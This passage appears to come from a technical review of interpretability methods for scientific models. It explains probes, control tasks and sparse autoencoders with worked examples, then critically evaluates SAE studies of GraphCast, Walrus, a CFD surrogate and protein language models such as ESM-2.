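*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed a way to measure how far a probe's accuracy on a real task exceeds what it can achieve by memorising. Hewitt and Liang trained probes on the language model ELMo to label each word in a sentence as one of 45 types, such as noun or verb. For the control task, they gave each distinct word a random label and used that label wherever the word appeared. No language model could have learned these labels, so a probe can get them right only by memorising them. A probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the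 real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes are almost equally accurate on the real task, but the one with a hidden layer can also memorise nearly any labelling, so its 97.3% accuracy is much weaker evidence about ELMo. Even the linear probe memorised a lot.

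Lees and colleagues, for example, recovered the missing averages in the British basins in two ways, by giving the probe each basin's identity number as an extra input and by using a nonlinear probe. They concluded that the LSTM contains the information but a linear probe is too weak to extract it. The first method doesn't support this, because a probe given the basin's identity can store its average. The second may not either, because the LSTM receives 21 fixed attributes for each basin, and a flexible probe might use traces of them in the cells to identify the basin and output a stored average. A control task in the style of Hewitt and Liang would give each basin a random average and test whether the nonlinear probe learned that too.

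### Neurons that respond to several things

A probe can find only quantities that someone has already measured. Noting when each neuron's activation is large often fails to show what else a layer contains, because one neuron responds to several unrelated things.

A network has little need to reserve a neuron for each concept, because the next layer computes weighted sums and can use a combination of neurons as easily as a single one. Sharing neurons also lets a layer represent more concepts. A layer of 512 neurons can have only 512 directions at right angles to one another, but many more if they can overlap slightly. The overlap does little harm when the concepts rarely occur together, and at any one place on Earth most kinds of weather are absent most of the time. Researchers call this arrangement *superposition*.

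Take a layer with two neurons and three concepts, each with a direction of length 1:

- cyclone: (0.6, 0.8)
- heavy rain: (0.8, −0.6)
- desert heat: (−1, 0)

A cyclone of strength 5 produces the activations (3, 4) in two neurons. Rain of strength 1 adds (0.8, −0.6), which makes (3.8, 3.4). The first neuron's activation is now 3.8, but rain of strength 4.75 with no cyclone would produce the same value. Someone would need both activations to tell the two situations apart, which is possible because cyclones and rain change the pair in different directions.

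### The sparse autoencoder

In this example the three directions are known in advance. In a real network nobody knows them, and a sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to learn them from a large sample of activations. It rewrites each list of activations v as a fixed offset b plus a few entries from a dictionary of m directions:

v ≈ b + α₁w₁ + α₂w₂ + … + αₘwₘ, with at most k of the α's different from zero

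Each direction w is a feature, and its α measures how strongly that feature is active. The limit k is essential because the dictionary has more features than the layer has neurons. Without it, infinitely many combinations of features would reproduce v exactly, and nearly all of them would be meaningless. The limit means the SAE does best when its features match patterns that recur in the data. If cyclones often push the activations in the same direction, one feature pointing that way can describe each of them with a single number.

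Finding the best few features for each v by trial and error is hopeless. There are about 10⁸⁰ ways to pick 32 features from 4,096. The encoder therefore takes a shortcut and computes a score for every feature with one matrix multiplication. The sparsity rule, TopK, keeps the k highest scores and sets the rest to zero:

α = TopK(W_enc (v − b))

The decoder adds up the surviving features:

v̂ = b + W_dec α

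The columns of W_dec are the features w. Their length is fixed at 1, since otherwise the SAE could double a feature and halve its α without changing the reconstruction, and the sizes of the α's would be arbitrary. Training adjusts both matrices and the offset to reduce the reconstruction loss, |v − v̂|², averaged over the sample.

For the two-neuron example, let k = 1 and b = 0, and let the encoder use the same three directions as the decoder. The scores for v = (3.8, 3.4) are

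cyclone: 0.6 × 3.8 + 0.8 × 3.4 = 5

heavy rain: 0.8 × 3.8 − 0.6 × 3.4 = 1

desert heat: −1 × 3.8 + 0 × 3.4 = −3.8

TopK keeps only the cyclone's 5, and the decoder returns 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4). The leftover error, (0.8, −0.6), is entirely the rain and has a squared length of 1. With k = 2, the SAE would also keep the rain and reproduce v exactly. A larger k gives a more accurate description but leaves a scientist more active features to interpret at every point.

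TopK has an awkward side effect. A feature that never makes the top k receives no correction during training, so it can stay useless forever. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) describes a remedy, which adds a second term to the loss:

loss = |v − v̂|² + (1/32) · |(v − v̂) − ê|²

Here ê is an attempt to reproduce the leftover error using only these "dead" features. This pulls them towards whatever the active features miss.

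### The eighth layer of GraphCast

MacMillan and Ouellette (2025), in *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, trained SAEs of this type on GraphCast. They ran single six-hour forecasts from 40 years of ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines a physical model with observations, and recorded the activations at the mesh nodes. This gave 2.39 billion lists of 512 numbers for each layer. They focused on layer 8 of the 16 processor layers and tried dictionaries of 2,048 to 16,384 features. Most of their results come from an SAE with 4,096 features, 32 of them active at each node, which they trained without weather labels.

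Many of the features vary with the time of day or the season. One is active over arid land in the early morning, and another over rainforests in daylight. Two others track the wet and dry parts of the tropics, and one tracks the seasonal heating of deserts.

Two features in GraphCast become more or less active as the extent of Arctic and Antarctic sea ice rises and falls. Sea ice is neither an input to GraphCast nor an output, so if the features do represent it, it is an intermediate quantity, like the river network's snow. MacMillan and Ouellette suggest that the model infers the ice from other variables. This is plausible, because GraphCast receives temperatures, and air over ice is much colder than air over open water.

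But they point out that they have shown only a correlation, and it's a weak kind. Sea ice has a strong yearly cycle, so any polar feature with the same seasonal timing would track it. Departures from the usual cycle would be a better test. For example, Arctic ice shrank to a record low in September 2012. A feature that represents ice should have shrunk too, while one that represents the season should have looked much as it does every September. Even a match in 2012 wouldn't show that the forecast depends on the feature.

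MacMillan and Ouellette also trained an SAE on a GraphCast with random parameters. Its features also had daily and yearly cycles, because these cycles are in the input data and remain after passing through a random network. Seasonal features alone are therefore no evidence of learning. The most active features of the untrained network mainly marked particular regions of the globe, while those of the trained network looked more like weather. They made this comparison by eye, and a sea-ice score for the untrained network would have been more informative. The same check with random parameters would be useful for the British rivers, since an untrained LSTM also carries some of the past weather forward in its cells.

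### Features tied to the mesh

Some features have no meteorological meaning. They activate at certain nodes of GraphCast's mesh largely regardless of the weather there, probably because of how the mesh is built. The mesh starts as an icosahedron with 12 corners, and six rounds of dividing each triangle into four produce the 40,962 nodes. Nodes from the early rounds keep their long-range connections, so they receive more messages, from further away, than nodes added later. The SAE processes all nodes the same way, so it must encode this difference in its features.

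MacMillan and Ouellette called these features undesirable for interpretation and left open whether they also harm the forecast. Gu and Last (2026) investigated this with the same SAE in *Auditing Learned Dynamics in Weather Models*. They rotated the input weather around the globe by up to 270 degrees and found six features whose activity stayed on the same nodes instead of moving with the weather. Removing one of them raised the global error in a 48-hour forecast of pressure-surface height by 19%. Removing a weather-independent feature that was locked to land areas and had similar coverage had almost no effect.

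This feature makes it harder to divide GraphCast into physical steps, because a complete decomposition would have to include it even though it corresponds to no known law or concept. The effect is not general, however, and many of the mesh-locked features matter much less.

### Cyclones and atmospheric rivers

For extreme weather, MacMillan and Ouellette had a better reference than their own eyes. They used a public dataset in which people had outlined tropical cyclones on weather maps, and took the years 2019 to 2021. For each feature they trained a probe with a single input,

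p = σ(aα + b)

where α is the feature's activity at a node, σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and p is the probability that the node lies in a cyclone. They scored each probe by

F1 = 2 · hits / (2 · hits + false alarms + misses)

The best feature, number 3243, scored 0.48. For example, a feature would get this score if 100 nodes were in cyclones and it flagged 100 nodes, 48 of them correctly. The errors are partly due to how people draw the edge of a storm. On maps, the feature picks out cyclones in every major ocean basin, and it followed Hurricane Ida in 2021 from the Gulf of Mexico to landfall.

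The best single neuron scored 0.01, which MacMillan and Ouellette call essentially random, but that's a little harsh. Only about one node in 10,000 is in a cyclone, so a detector that caught every cyclone node and wrongly flagged just 2% of the others would also score 0.01, while random guessing would score around 0.0002. The SAE feature has an advantage because TopK sets it to exactly zero at most nodes, which prevents most false alarms, while a neuron is hardly ever exactly zero. Some of the gap between the feature's score and the neuron's may therefore come from the sparsity rule. The neuron's low score also doesn't show that the 512 neurons together lack information about cyclones, since the SAE computes its features only from those neurons. A linear probe on all 512 would be a more natural comparison.

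Atmospheric rivers gave a different result. Lam and colleagues describe these as narrow bands that carry most of the water vapour moving towards the poles at middle latitudes and bring 30% to 65% of the yearly precipitation on the US West Coast. Meteorologists measure their strength by integrated vapour transport:

IVT = (1/g) · |∫ q **u** dp|

where q is humidity, **u** is the horizontal wind, p is pressure, g is the acceleration due to gravity, and the integral runs through the depth of the atmosphere. Humid air that stands still has an IVT of zero. GraphCast predicts both wind and humidity but never outputs their product.

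One of the best features was active along the band of high IVT in a storm that hit California in February 2019, and it did not respond to all moist air. But a single neuron reached an F1 of 0.30, and only one of the SAEs did worse. MacMillan and Ouellette suggest that this is because atmospheric rivers are closely tied to moisture, which a single neuron could track. For atmospheric blocking, in which a stationary high-pressure system diverts the usual westerly winds, no feature scored above 0.1. GraphCast may represent blocking in a way that a single feature at a single node can't capture, because a block is defined by its size and how long it lasts.

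*Mechanistic interpretability of atmospheric rivers in GraphCast* (Mathai, Higgins and colleagues, 2026) is a more detailed follow-up. It found features that track a river's intensity and persist through the depth of the processor, according to *Tropical Cyclone Attributes in Sparse Autoencoder Features of an AI Weather Model* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), which reports a similar analysis for cyclones. A feature that tracks intensity is more useful than an on/off detector because a step that calculates rainfall would need the amount of arriving vapour as an input.

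### A stronger and a weaker Hurricane Ida

A feature that is active in hurricanes might not affect the forecast. It might also represent something simpler, such as strong rotation at certain latitudes. MacMillan and Ouellette therefore changed the cyclone feature during a model run and observed what happened to the forecast storm.

They multiplied the feature's activity by 1 + γ, decoded the result, and added back the part of the activations that the SAE had failed to reproduce. Everything except the chosen feature cancels out, which leaves

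v_new = v + γ · α · w

where α is the activity of the cyclone feature at the node and w is its direction. In the two-neuron example, α is 5, so γ = 0.1 changes the activations from (3.8, 3.4) to (4.1, 3.8). Nodes where the feature is inactive stay exactly as they were.

The forecast started at noon UTC on 28 August 2021, as Ida began to intensify rapidly, and ran for 40 steps, or ten days. At each step, MacMillan and Ouellette changed the feature in layer 8 and let the rest of the network run normally. They set γ to −0.5, −0.1, −0.05, 0, 0.05, 0.1 and 0.5. Higher values gave the storm stronger winds and lower central pressure. At 0.5 the storm grew to an unphysical strength, but at the other values it followed roughly the same path and weakened over land as usual. Other cyclones responded similarly. The effect can build up because a stronger storm activates the feature more at the next step,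 so the multiplication then applies to a larger number.

They also checked whether the altered storms obeyed physical laws. The first was mass continuity. Air that flows into a region horizontally has to leave it vertically:

∇ · **u** + ∂ω/∂p = 0

where ω is the vertical motion, measured as a rate of change of pressure. The second was hydrostatic balance, in which the pressure at each height supports the weight of the air above. It fixes the vertical distance ΔZ between two pressure levels from the average temperature T of the air between them (with a small correction for humidity):

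ΔZ = (R T / g) · ln(p₁ / p₂)

where R is the gas constant for dry air. At 270 kelvin, the layer between 850 and 700 hectopascals should be about 1,530 metres thick. If the altered forecast warmed this layer by 1% without thickening it by about 15 metres, the error would show up in the check. Both laws held approximately for most values of γ. The reference data don't satisfy hydrostatic balance perfectly either, and the law is less accurate near a hurricane, where air accelerates upwards.

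The third check is specific to rotating storms. In gradient wind balance, the pull of the pressure towards the centre matches the centrifugal and Coriolis forces:

g · ∂Z/∂r = v²/r + f v

where r is the distance from the eye, v is now the wind speed around it, ∂Z/∂r is the slope of a pressure surface and f depends on latitude. Fifty kilometres from the eye, at Ida's latitude, a wind of 40 metres per second requires a slope of about 3.5 metres per kilometre. A wind of 44 requires about 4.3. So a 10% increase in wind has to come with a 20% steeper slope, and a forecast that simply scaled both by 10% would fail the test. For moderate values of γ, the winds calculated from the pressure slope closely matched the winds in the forecast.

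The experiment shows that changing this feature changes a hurricane's forecast strength, which no probe could have shown. The physical checks are harder to interpret because eight more processor layers and the decoder run after the change, and they were trained to produce realistic weather. MacMillan and Ouellette acknowledge that these later stages may restore the balance between wind and pressure whatever the change was. The experiment also doesn't rule out the simpler explanation that the feature represents rotation near the surface, since amplifying that would presumably strengthen the storm too. A useful control would be an equally large change in a random direction or to another feature. Gu and Last later included such controls when they altered other features in GraphCast.

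### Vortices behind a cylinder

SAEs work on other graph networks too. Hu and Liu (2025), in *Interpreting CFD Surrogates through Sparse Autoencoders*, applied one to a surrogate for simulating flow around a cylinder, where the fluid sheds vortices alternately from the two sides. The surrogate stores 128 numbers at each mesh node, and the SAE expands these to 1,024 features. It has no TopK rule. Its loss instead charges for the total activity z of the features:

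loss = |v − v̂|² + λ · (|z₁| + |z₂| + … + |zₘ|)

A larger λ makes more of the features inactive, but the number left active varies from node to node.

To test whether the features relate to the physics, Hu and Liu marked the 10% of nodes with the highest vorticity (the local spin of the fluid) at each moment. They selected the features whose activity varied most and compared the nodes where these were jointly strongest with the marked nodes. The F1 score was 0.60, compared with 0.09 for picking nodes at random and 0.49 for principal component analysis. Ranking nodes by the magnitude of their 128-number vector, without any SAE, scored 0.55, so the SAE added little. When Hu and Liu selected features by entropy instead, the SAE also scored 0.55, although they write that it beat every baseline.

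The score is also weak evidence that the surrogate represents vorticity as a distinct quantity. It combines many features, so it can't show that any one of them represents vorticity. Vorticity is high beside solid surfaces, because fluid sticks to them and the flow changes sharply nearby, and the surrogate's data already label which nodes are walls. The 20 most active nodes lay on the cylinder's surface, and the wake filled in only as Hu and Liu expanded the selection to 300. Features that marked the cylinder would therefore contribute to the score even if they didn't calculate vorticity. Individual features did concentrate on separate parts of the flow, which is more encouraging, but Hu and Liu didn't alter any of them to see whether the simulation changed.

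### What the features leave out

An SAE with 32 active features never reproduces 512 activations exactly. In the Ida experiment, MacMillan and Ouellette had to add the leftover error back so that omitting it wouldn't disturb the forecast. Anything in that error affects the forecast without appearing in any feature. An SAE could also have a low average error and still be bad at describing rare events such as cyclones, which occupy one node in 10,000.

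Features from layer 8 also capture only an intermediate stage of the calculation. They may show that the layer represents a cyclone, but not which operation produced the representation or what layer 9 does with it. Training a separate SAE on every layer gives 16 dictionaries with no built-in correspondence between them, and even two SAEs trained on the same layer can differ. Instead of using dictionaries, researchers at LMU Munich pass GraphCast's intermediate activations directly to its own decoder, which turns them into a weather map. According to Liu and colleagues' summary of the results, the decoded forecasts improve gradually from layer to layer. A forecaster can read these maps easily, but they too show only intermediate results and not the operations between them.

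MacMillan and Ouellette also left out GraphCast's edge data because storing it would take roughly ten times the space. Each message-passing layer updates a list of 512 numbers for every edge of the mesh, in addition to those for the nodes, and there are 327,660 edges, eight times as many as nodes. Edges connect one location with another, so they are a natural place to look for the movement of heat or moisture, which an analysis of nodes alone could miss.

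A more basic doubt is whether activations are sums of features. *Beyond Linear Superposition* (Cheon, 2026) argues that this assumption suits the atmosphere poorly because atmospheric dynamics are highly nonlinear, and it proposes an SAE with a more flexible encoder. The argument isn't conclusive, because a quantity can change nonlinearly and still have a simple representation. For example, snowmelt stops abruptly when the snow runs out, yet a linear probe recovered snow depth from the LSTM reasonably well.

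Most of the 4,096 features still have no name. MacMillan and Ouellette describe only about a dozen in detail. They compared the cyclone and atmospheric-river features with labelled events and the sea-ice features with satellite records, but named most of the others by looking at maps of where each was active.

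## Giving a feature a name that a scientist can check

An SAE returns thousands of numbered features without descriptions. A scientist who calls one of them "cyclone" is predicting where it will be active and where it won't. In the river network, a feature called "stored snow" should be close to zero in August, rise on cold, wet days and fall during a warm week in January. Anyone with snow records can check this. The check has to use winters that weren't used to choose the name, because among thousands of features, some will fit a few winters by chance.

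| Way of naming | What the researcher compares | Usual score |
|---|---|---|
| Expert inspection | The cases in which the feature is most active | Often none |
| Labelled data | Where the feature is active and where the label applies | F1 |
| Physical diagnostic | The feature's strength and a calculated quantity | Rank correlation |
| Written description | Activity predicted from the description and actual activity | Correlation on unseen cases |

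### Experts and their labels

Expert inspection can find patterns that nobody has labelled. *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* applied an SAE to a model that predicts how much heat nanobodies (small antibody fragments) can withstand. Some features associated with high stability corresponded to disulfide bonds, which chemists already knew to be stabilising. Others corresponded to amino acids with no established role, which a laboratory could test. But naming the features relied heavily on manual analysis, and an expert who looks at enough examples can find a plausible explanation for almost any feature.

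Expert judgement is easier to test when the experts write it down beforehand. In *Example-Based Concept Analysis Framework for Deep Weather Forecast Models*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025) compiled labels from the Korea Meteorological Agency's daily reviews of its own forecasts and from reports on heavy rainfall. The labels give the mechanism behind each rain system, such as a stationary front or the edge of the North Pacific High. They trained a linear classifier for each mechanism on activations from a network that predicts rainfall from radar images. For a new storm, the system shows a forecaster the most likely mechanisms and three past storms with similar activations. In a test of the search, a little under half of the retrieved storms shared the new storm's label.

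These labels describe causes that a radar image doesn't show directly. The network also receives the date, and the North Pacific High affects Korea mainly in summer. The season alone could therefore explain part of a classifier's success, as with soil moisture in Britain. Comparing storms from the same month would separate the effect of the season from that of the labelled cause.

### Thousands of chances for a lucky match

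Suppose a researcher compares 22,528 features with one physical quantity, using a test that wrongly passes 1% of unrelated features. About 225 features will pass even if none of them is related to the quantity. Testing the features against more labels produces more false matches. *RumiFold* (2026), a language model that predicts protein structure and function, has 16,384 features in its SAE, and its developers compared them with 9,276 biological concepts, for a total of about 152 million pairs.

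The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. With 22,528 features, a 1% limit becomes about 0.00004% for each feature. A permutation test shuffles the labels or measurements many times and records how high the scores get when any real connection is gone. Researchers can also choose the names on one set of cases and score them on another, or repeat the whole procedure on an untrained network or dictionary.

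*RumiFold* used an untrained dictionary as its control. Its labelling rule named 13.7% of the trained features and 1.1% of the untrained ones. If chance matches are equally common in both, about 8% of the trained features' names are due to chance. That rate is tolerable for a catalogue, but anyone relying on a particular name would still want to test it separately.

### Ranking Walrus's features by enstrophy

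Walrus, the physics foundation model, has no database of labelled flows to match against. Rosenfeld and Sonnewald therefore used a physical diagnostic, enstrophy, which measures the total amount of rotation in a flow:

ℰ = ∫ |ω|² dA

Here ω is the vorticity and the integral covers the whole area of the flow. If four cells of area 1 have vorticities of 3, −1, 0 and 2, the enstrophy is 9 + 1 + 0 + 4 = 14. Squaring makes clockwise and anticlockwise rotation count equally and gives extra weight to strong vortices.

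Rosenfeld and Sonnewald trained an SAE with 22,528 features, 32 of them active at a time, on the middle layer of Walrus. Their test case was a shear flow, in which neighbouring bands of fluid slide past each other and roll up into vortices while carrying a dye-like tracer. At each time step they added up a feature's activity over all 1,024 positions. They then compared these totals with the enstrophy using Spearman's rank correlation, which for n values without ties is

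ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / [n (n² − 1)]

where d is the difference between the two ranks at each time step. For example, if enstrophy takes the values 90, 70, 40 and 30 while a feature takes 8, 5, 6 and 1, two of the ranks differ by 1 and ρ is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8.

In the reference simulation, the best feature had a correlation of 0.85 with enstrophy. Rosenfeld and Sonnewald shuffled the enstrophy values 100 times, and 99% of the resulting correlations were below 0.30. About 10% of all features exceed this threshold according to the paper's text, which would be more than 2,000 features (a figure caption gives 6%). Rosenfeld and Sonnewald conclude that enstrophy does not distinguish well between features.

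There is probably a simple reason for this. The equations of the simulation contain no driving force, and in a two-dimensional flow of this kind enstrophy can only fall:

dℰ/dt = −2ν ∫ |∇ω|² dA ≤ 0

where ν is the viscosity. Rank correlation uses only the order of the values, and if enstrophy falls at every step, its order is just the order of time. A feature that fades steadily during the run will therefore score close to 1, whatever it represents. Shuffling doesn't correct for this because it destroys the steady decline along with everything else, so almost any fading feature beats the shuffled data. The sea-ice features in GraphCast had a similar weakness, with the seasons in place of elapsed time. A second ranking, apparently against the rate at which enstrophy changes, gave a best correlation of only 0.50 and a threshold of 0.48. It would be more informative to compare many simulations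 at the same time step and see whether the feature is stronger in those with more enstrophy.

Rosenfeld and Sonnewald also mapped the top features in three simulations. At step 15, the maps for two of the simulations were very similar. In both, feature 7090 marked one set of bands and feature 8245 marked the bands in between. The ten features that ranked highest across the whole dataset all matched in this way, but the similarity had largely disappeared at steps 40, 60 and 80. Feature 1453 covered a large central area throughout one simulation but appeared only in the first snapshot of the second. In the third simulation, the top features showed hardly any pattern.

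The third simulation has the same Reynolds number as the first, so its fluid is equally viscous, but the tracer spreads out faster. The tracer doesn't affect the flow, so if both runs began with the same flow, their vorticity would be identical, and features that appear in only one of them would have to be responding to the tracer. A good next test would be to match features to the tracer and velocity at each position.

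Rosenfeld and Sonnewald suggest that the patterns may fade because Walrus smooths out the flow, because it spreads its representation over many weak features, or both. Smoothing seems less likely because they gave Walrus fresh input from the numerical simulation for every prediction, so it could not build up over time. They also acknowledge that the SAE, the choice of layer or the ranking could have caused the instability. The study therefore doesn't justify giving any of the features a name like "vortex", though Walrus may still have a stable representation of vortices.

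### One cyclone, many features

Retraining an SAE on GraphCast from a different random start produces a different dictionary of features, so "feature 613" means nothing outside the dictionary it came from. Liu and colleagues asked whether anything more general stays the same after retraining. They trained 80 SAEs, five at each of GraphCast's 16 processor layers, and compared their features with 205 tropical cyclones from 2018 and 2019.

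They measured three properties every six hours. For position, they computed the F1 score between the nodes where a feature was active and the area of strong winds. For pressure structure, they computed the rank correlation between a feature's activity and how far the pressure around the storm was below normal. For intensity, they rescaled the feature's peak activity and the storm's lowest pressure anomaly from 0 to 1, then subtracted the storm's value from the feature's. A storm at 0.8 and a feature at 0.6 give −0.2, so the feature understates the storm's intensity.

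In the main SAE for layer 8, feature 613 matched cyclones best, with a median F1 of 0.51 and a median pressure correlation of 0.64. During Hurricane Dorian in 2019, it was weak and patchy while the storm was forming, reached an F1 of 0.85 near the storm's peak, and declined before the storm ended. "Organised cyclone" would therefore be a better name for it than "cyclone".

To measure how widely a property is spread over features, Liu and colleagues turned the scores into shares p that add up to 1 and calculated an effective number of features:

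N = 1 / Σp²

N is 1 when one feature has all of the score and 4 when four features share it equally. The four best position scores in the main SAE were 0.512, 0.203, 0.186 and 0.154. Their shares are 0.49, 0.19, 0.18 and 0.15, which gives N = 3.1. So N can be above 3 even when the best feature scores more than twice as high as the next.

Over the whole dictionary, the effective number of features was 18.5 for position, 59.5 for pressure structure and 703 for intensity. The intensity figure is hard to interpret because the score measures improvement over a feature that is always zero. A feature fixed at a typical storm's intensity would improve on that baseline without tracking any change in intensity. Correlating the feature's strength with the storm's intensity would have avoided this problem.

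Liu and colleagues describe the organisation as "distributed but partially bundled", meaning that each property involves several features, and position and pressure structure share some of them. They report that this recurred in all five SAEs at layer 8. The effective number of features among the top four, which can range from 1 to 4, was between 3.1 and 3.9 for position but between 1.2 and 2.9 for pressure structure, so the SAEs agreed only loosely on the latter. The best feature's F1 varied from 0.35 to 0.51, and its lead over the runner-up from 0.03 to 0.31. In one SAE, the best feature for position was not the best for pressure. A firmer result is that in all 80 dictionaries, the feature that best matched cyclone positions was also positively correlated with the pressure pattern.

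Liu and colleagues' most useful result for a decomposition came from comparing the activity of each layer's best position feature with the storm now and six hours ahead, the time GraphCast predicts. Up to layer 7, the features matched the current position at least as well as the future one. From layer 8 onwards, they matched the future position better, and from layer 9 the same was true of the pressure pattern. The shift is small, because a typical cyclone moves about 100 kilometres in six hours, roughly the distance between neighbouring mesh nodes. But it suggests that the model's representation of the storm shifts to its future position about halfway through the processor.

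Liu and colleagues point out that this is still a correspondence between features and storms, and it doesn't show that GraphCast uses these features to make its forecast.

### Proteins that come with labels

Biologists have an advantage over weather and fluid researchers because they have spent decades annotating proteins. Curators of the Swiss-Prot database record which amino acids in a protein bind a metal, form a bond or belong to a known structural unit called a domain. Protein language models learn from amino acid sequences alone, typically by filling in missing amino acids. Researchers can therefore compare a model's features with labels that weren't used to train it.

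*InterPLM* (Simon and Zou, 2024) compared features from the smallest version of the protein model ESM-2 with 433 Swiss-Prot concepts. This version has six layers of 320 neurons each, and the sparse autoencoders had 10,240 features per layer. A feature matched a concept if its F1 score was above 0.5 on two separate sets of 25,000 proteins. In the best layer, 2,548 features matched at least one concept. The features covered up to 143 concepts, compared with 15 for individual neurons. These counts are from the 2024 preprint; the study appeared in *Nature Methods* in 2025.

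An ordinary F1 score would have missed many of these. Feature 7653 is active on two amino acids in a domain that is hundreds long. It is never wrong, but it finds only 1.1% of the domain's amino acids, so its F1 is 0.02. Simon and Zou therefore calculated

precision = correct amino acids / all active amino acids

recall = domains with at least one correct amino acid / all domains

With this definition, the feature's recall and F1 are both 1. The change is reasonable, but a high score now shows only that a feature marks something inside the domain, not that it marks the whole domain.

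A match can also give a feature too narrow a name. Three features matched a barrel-shaped domain found in one family of bacterial receptors, with scores of 0.998, 0.79 and 0.61. Only the first was specific to those receptors, while the other two were active on barrel shapes in general.

As a control, Simon and Zou shuffled ESM-2's parameters and trained new SAEs on the shuffled model. None of the new features matched a Swiss-Prot concept, although hundreds matched single amino acids, which are visible in the input. This is stronger evidence of learning than the comparison by eye between trained and untrained versions of GraphCast. Larger models seem to have more recognisable features. *InterPLM* reports that the 650-million-parameter version of ESM-2 captures substantially more interpretable concepts than the smallest version, which has 8 million.

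Some apparent errors turned out to be gaps in the Swiss-Prot database. Feature 939 is active at one position in a short pattern called a Nudix box. It was strongly active on one protein with no Nudix box listed in Swiss-Prot, but another database, InterPro, confirmed that the protein has one. A second feature led Simon and Zou to a missing domain in the same way. They also proposed binding sites in some bacterial enzymes, but these need testing. An open review of *InterPLM* noted that BLAST, a standard tool for finding similar sequences, could probably have supplied such annotations too. That limits the practical gain, but the InterPro match is still good evidence for the feature's name.

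Laboratory measurements provide an even more independent check. *Decoding Loss-of-Function Variants with Sparse Concept Features of ESM-2* examined mutations that weaken named features, such as a feature for a site that binds the energy-carrying molecule ATP. Proteins had lost more function in experiments when the mutation silenced a feature at more positions.

A feature's name can still fail to fit new cases. Evo 2, a language model for DNA, has a feature that its developers identified as marking prophages, which are viruses embedded in bacterial genomes. *LAMBDA*, a benchmark, tested the feature on other genomes and found that it marked prophages cleanly in some but gave a noisy or misplaced signal in others. The feature's average score was 0.64, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. A classifier built on the same model scored 0.68.

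### Descriptions for features without a label

Swiss-Prot concepts matched fewer than 20% of ESM-2's features overall, and some kinds of pattern have few curated labels. According to *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model*, the main catalogue of short functional motifs had only about 350 entries in 2025. Simon and Zou therefore asked the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet to describe 1,200 features in words. For each feature, Claude received database records for about 40 proteins and the feature's activity on them. It then used its description to predict the feature's peak activity on proteins it hadn't seen.

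The median correlation between predicted and actual activity was 0.72, so a typical description accounted for about half of the variation. Features with poor Swiss-Prot matches were about as easy to describe as the others. But the test proteins included far more active cases than a random sample would. Suppose a feature is active in one protein in 1,000 and its description wrongly fits 1% of the rest. A biologist who used that description to search a whole database would find ten false matches for every real one. Another useful test would be to give Claude a different feature's description, since it may be able to predict much of the activity from the database records alone.

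Gujral and colleagues at MIT used a similar method in a 2025 study in *PNAS*. MIT News' *Researchers glimpse the inner workings of protein language models* explains that they expanded a representation from 480 neurons to about 20,000, then had Claude compare the features with known facts about each protein. The article doesn't give a count of matched concepts, but it reports that the most common were protein families and certain functions, including several metabolic processes. James Fraser, a biophysicist not involved in the study, was impressed but doubted how practical the method is. "We've got AI interpreting AI," he told Lius in *Researchers Decode How Protein Language Models Think, Making AI More Transparent*. Testing descriptions on unseen proteins partly answers him, because it checks each description against the feature's actual activity.

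### How much a reader can manage

Even if every feature had a perfect name, a scientist would still have a lot to read. With 32 active features at each of 40,962 nodes, one layer of GraphCast has 1.3 million active values in a six-hour step. That's a sixteenth of the original number of activations, but a storm 600 kilometres across still covers about 23 nodes, which have more than 700 active values per layer. The SAE in *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026) has 64 active features for each amino acid, which is still 19,200 values for a protein of 300 amino acids. A reader needs to learn each name only once, and many of the values may not matter for a given prediction. But a list of active features doesn't show which ones can be ignored, so it falls well short of the Department of Energy's "human-manageable" steps.

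There is little evidence on how experts use explanations. *National Weather Service (NWS) Forecasters' Perceptions of AI/ML*, based on interviews with 29 US forecasters, says the field lacks empirical evidence on how forecasters view machine learning in their work. The GraphCast and Walrus studies did not test whether feature names help a forecaster anticipate the model's errors, which is the result that would matter most.

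The closest work is *Explainable AI-Based Interface System for Weather Forecasting Model* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025), which drew on sixteen online meetings with Korea's National Institute of Meteorological Sciences and three consultations with outside experts. The forecasters wanted to know how the model performs in each type of rainfall, which early signs it uses to predict that a rain cell will grow or move, and how far to trust a particular forecast. Only the second request concerns the model's reasoning. Kim and colleagues report that their explanations increased users' trust and helped with decisions, but that users preferred intuitive explanations to those produced by explanation algorithms. More trust is an improvement only if it is warranted, which a survey of users can't establish.

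The consultations also showed a limit of expert judgement. In one case, a rain system was moving in from beyond the radar's range, and the attribution map highlighted the edge of the radar image. Kim and colleagues considered this an artifact. Highlighting the edge makes little meteorological sense, but the network had no data from beyond it, so the map may have accurately shown what the network relied on.

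Kim and colleagues averaged attribution maps over 75 cases and found that the network uses rain within about 150 kilometres of the place it is forecasting for. Weather moving at 60 kilometres an hour covers that distance in two and a half hours, so they suggest that the network's forecasts may be guesses from about the third hour onwards. A forecaster can remember this limit and check it against past forecasts.

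## Changing a hidden quantity to test whether the model uses it

Suppose one of the river network's memory cells follows the snowpack perfectly, but the weight connecting it to the predicted flow is zero. A probe could read the snowpack from this cell without error, yet the forecast would be the same if the cell didn't exist. This can happen because training doesn't penalise a network for carrying information it never uses. To find out whether the forecast depends on the snow information in the cell, a hydrologist has to intervene by changing the cell during a run and recording what happens to the predicted flow.

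### Removing, scaling and adding a feature

In the Hurricane Ida experiment, v is the list of activations, w is a feature's direction and α is how active the feature is.

| Change | New activations | What a response shows |
|---|---|---|
| Remove | v − αw | The output depends on the feature in this case |
| Scale | v + γαw | How strongly the output follows the feature where it is already active |
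| Add | v + βw | The direction can produce the effect where the feature was absent |

In the river model, removing the stored snow in May tests whether the forecast flood depends on it. Increasing the stored snow by 10% tests whether the season's meltwater grows by about 10%. Adding stored snow in a snowless year tests whether it is enough to make the model forecast a flood.

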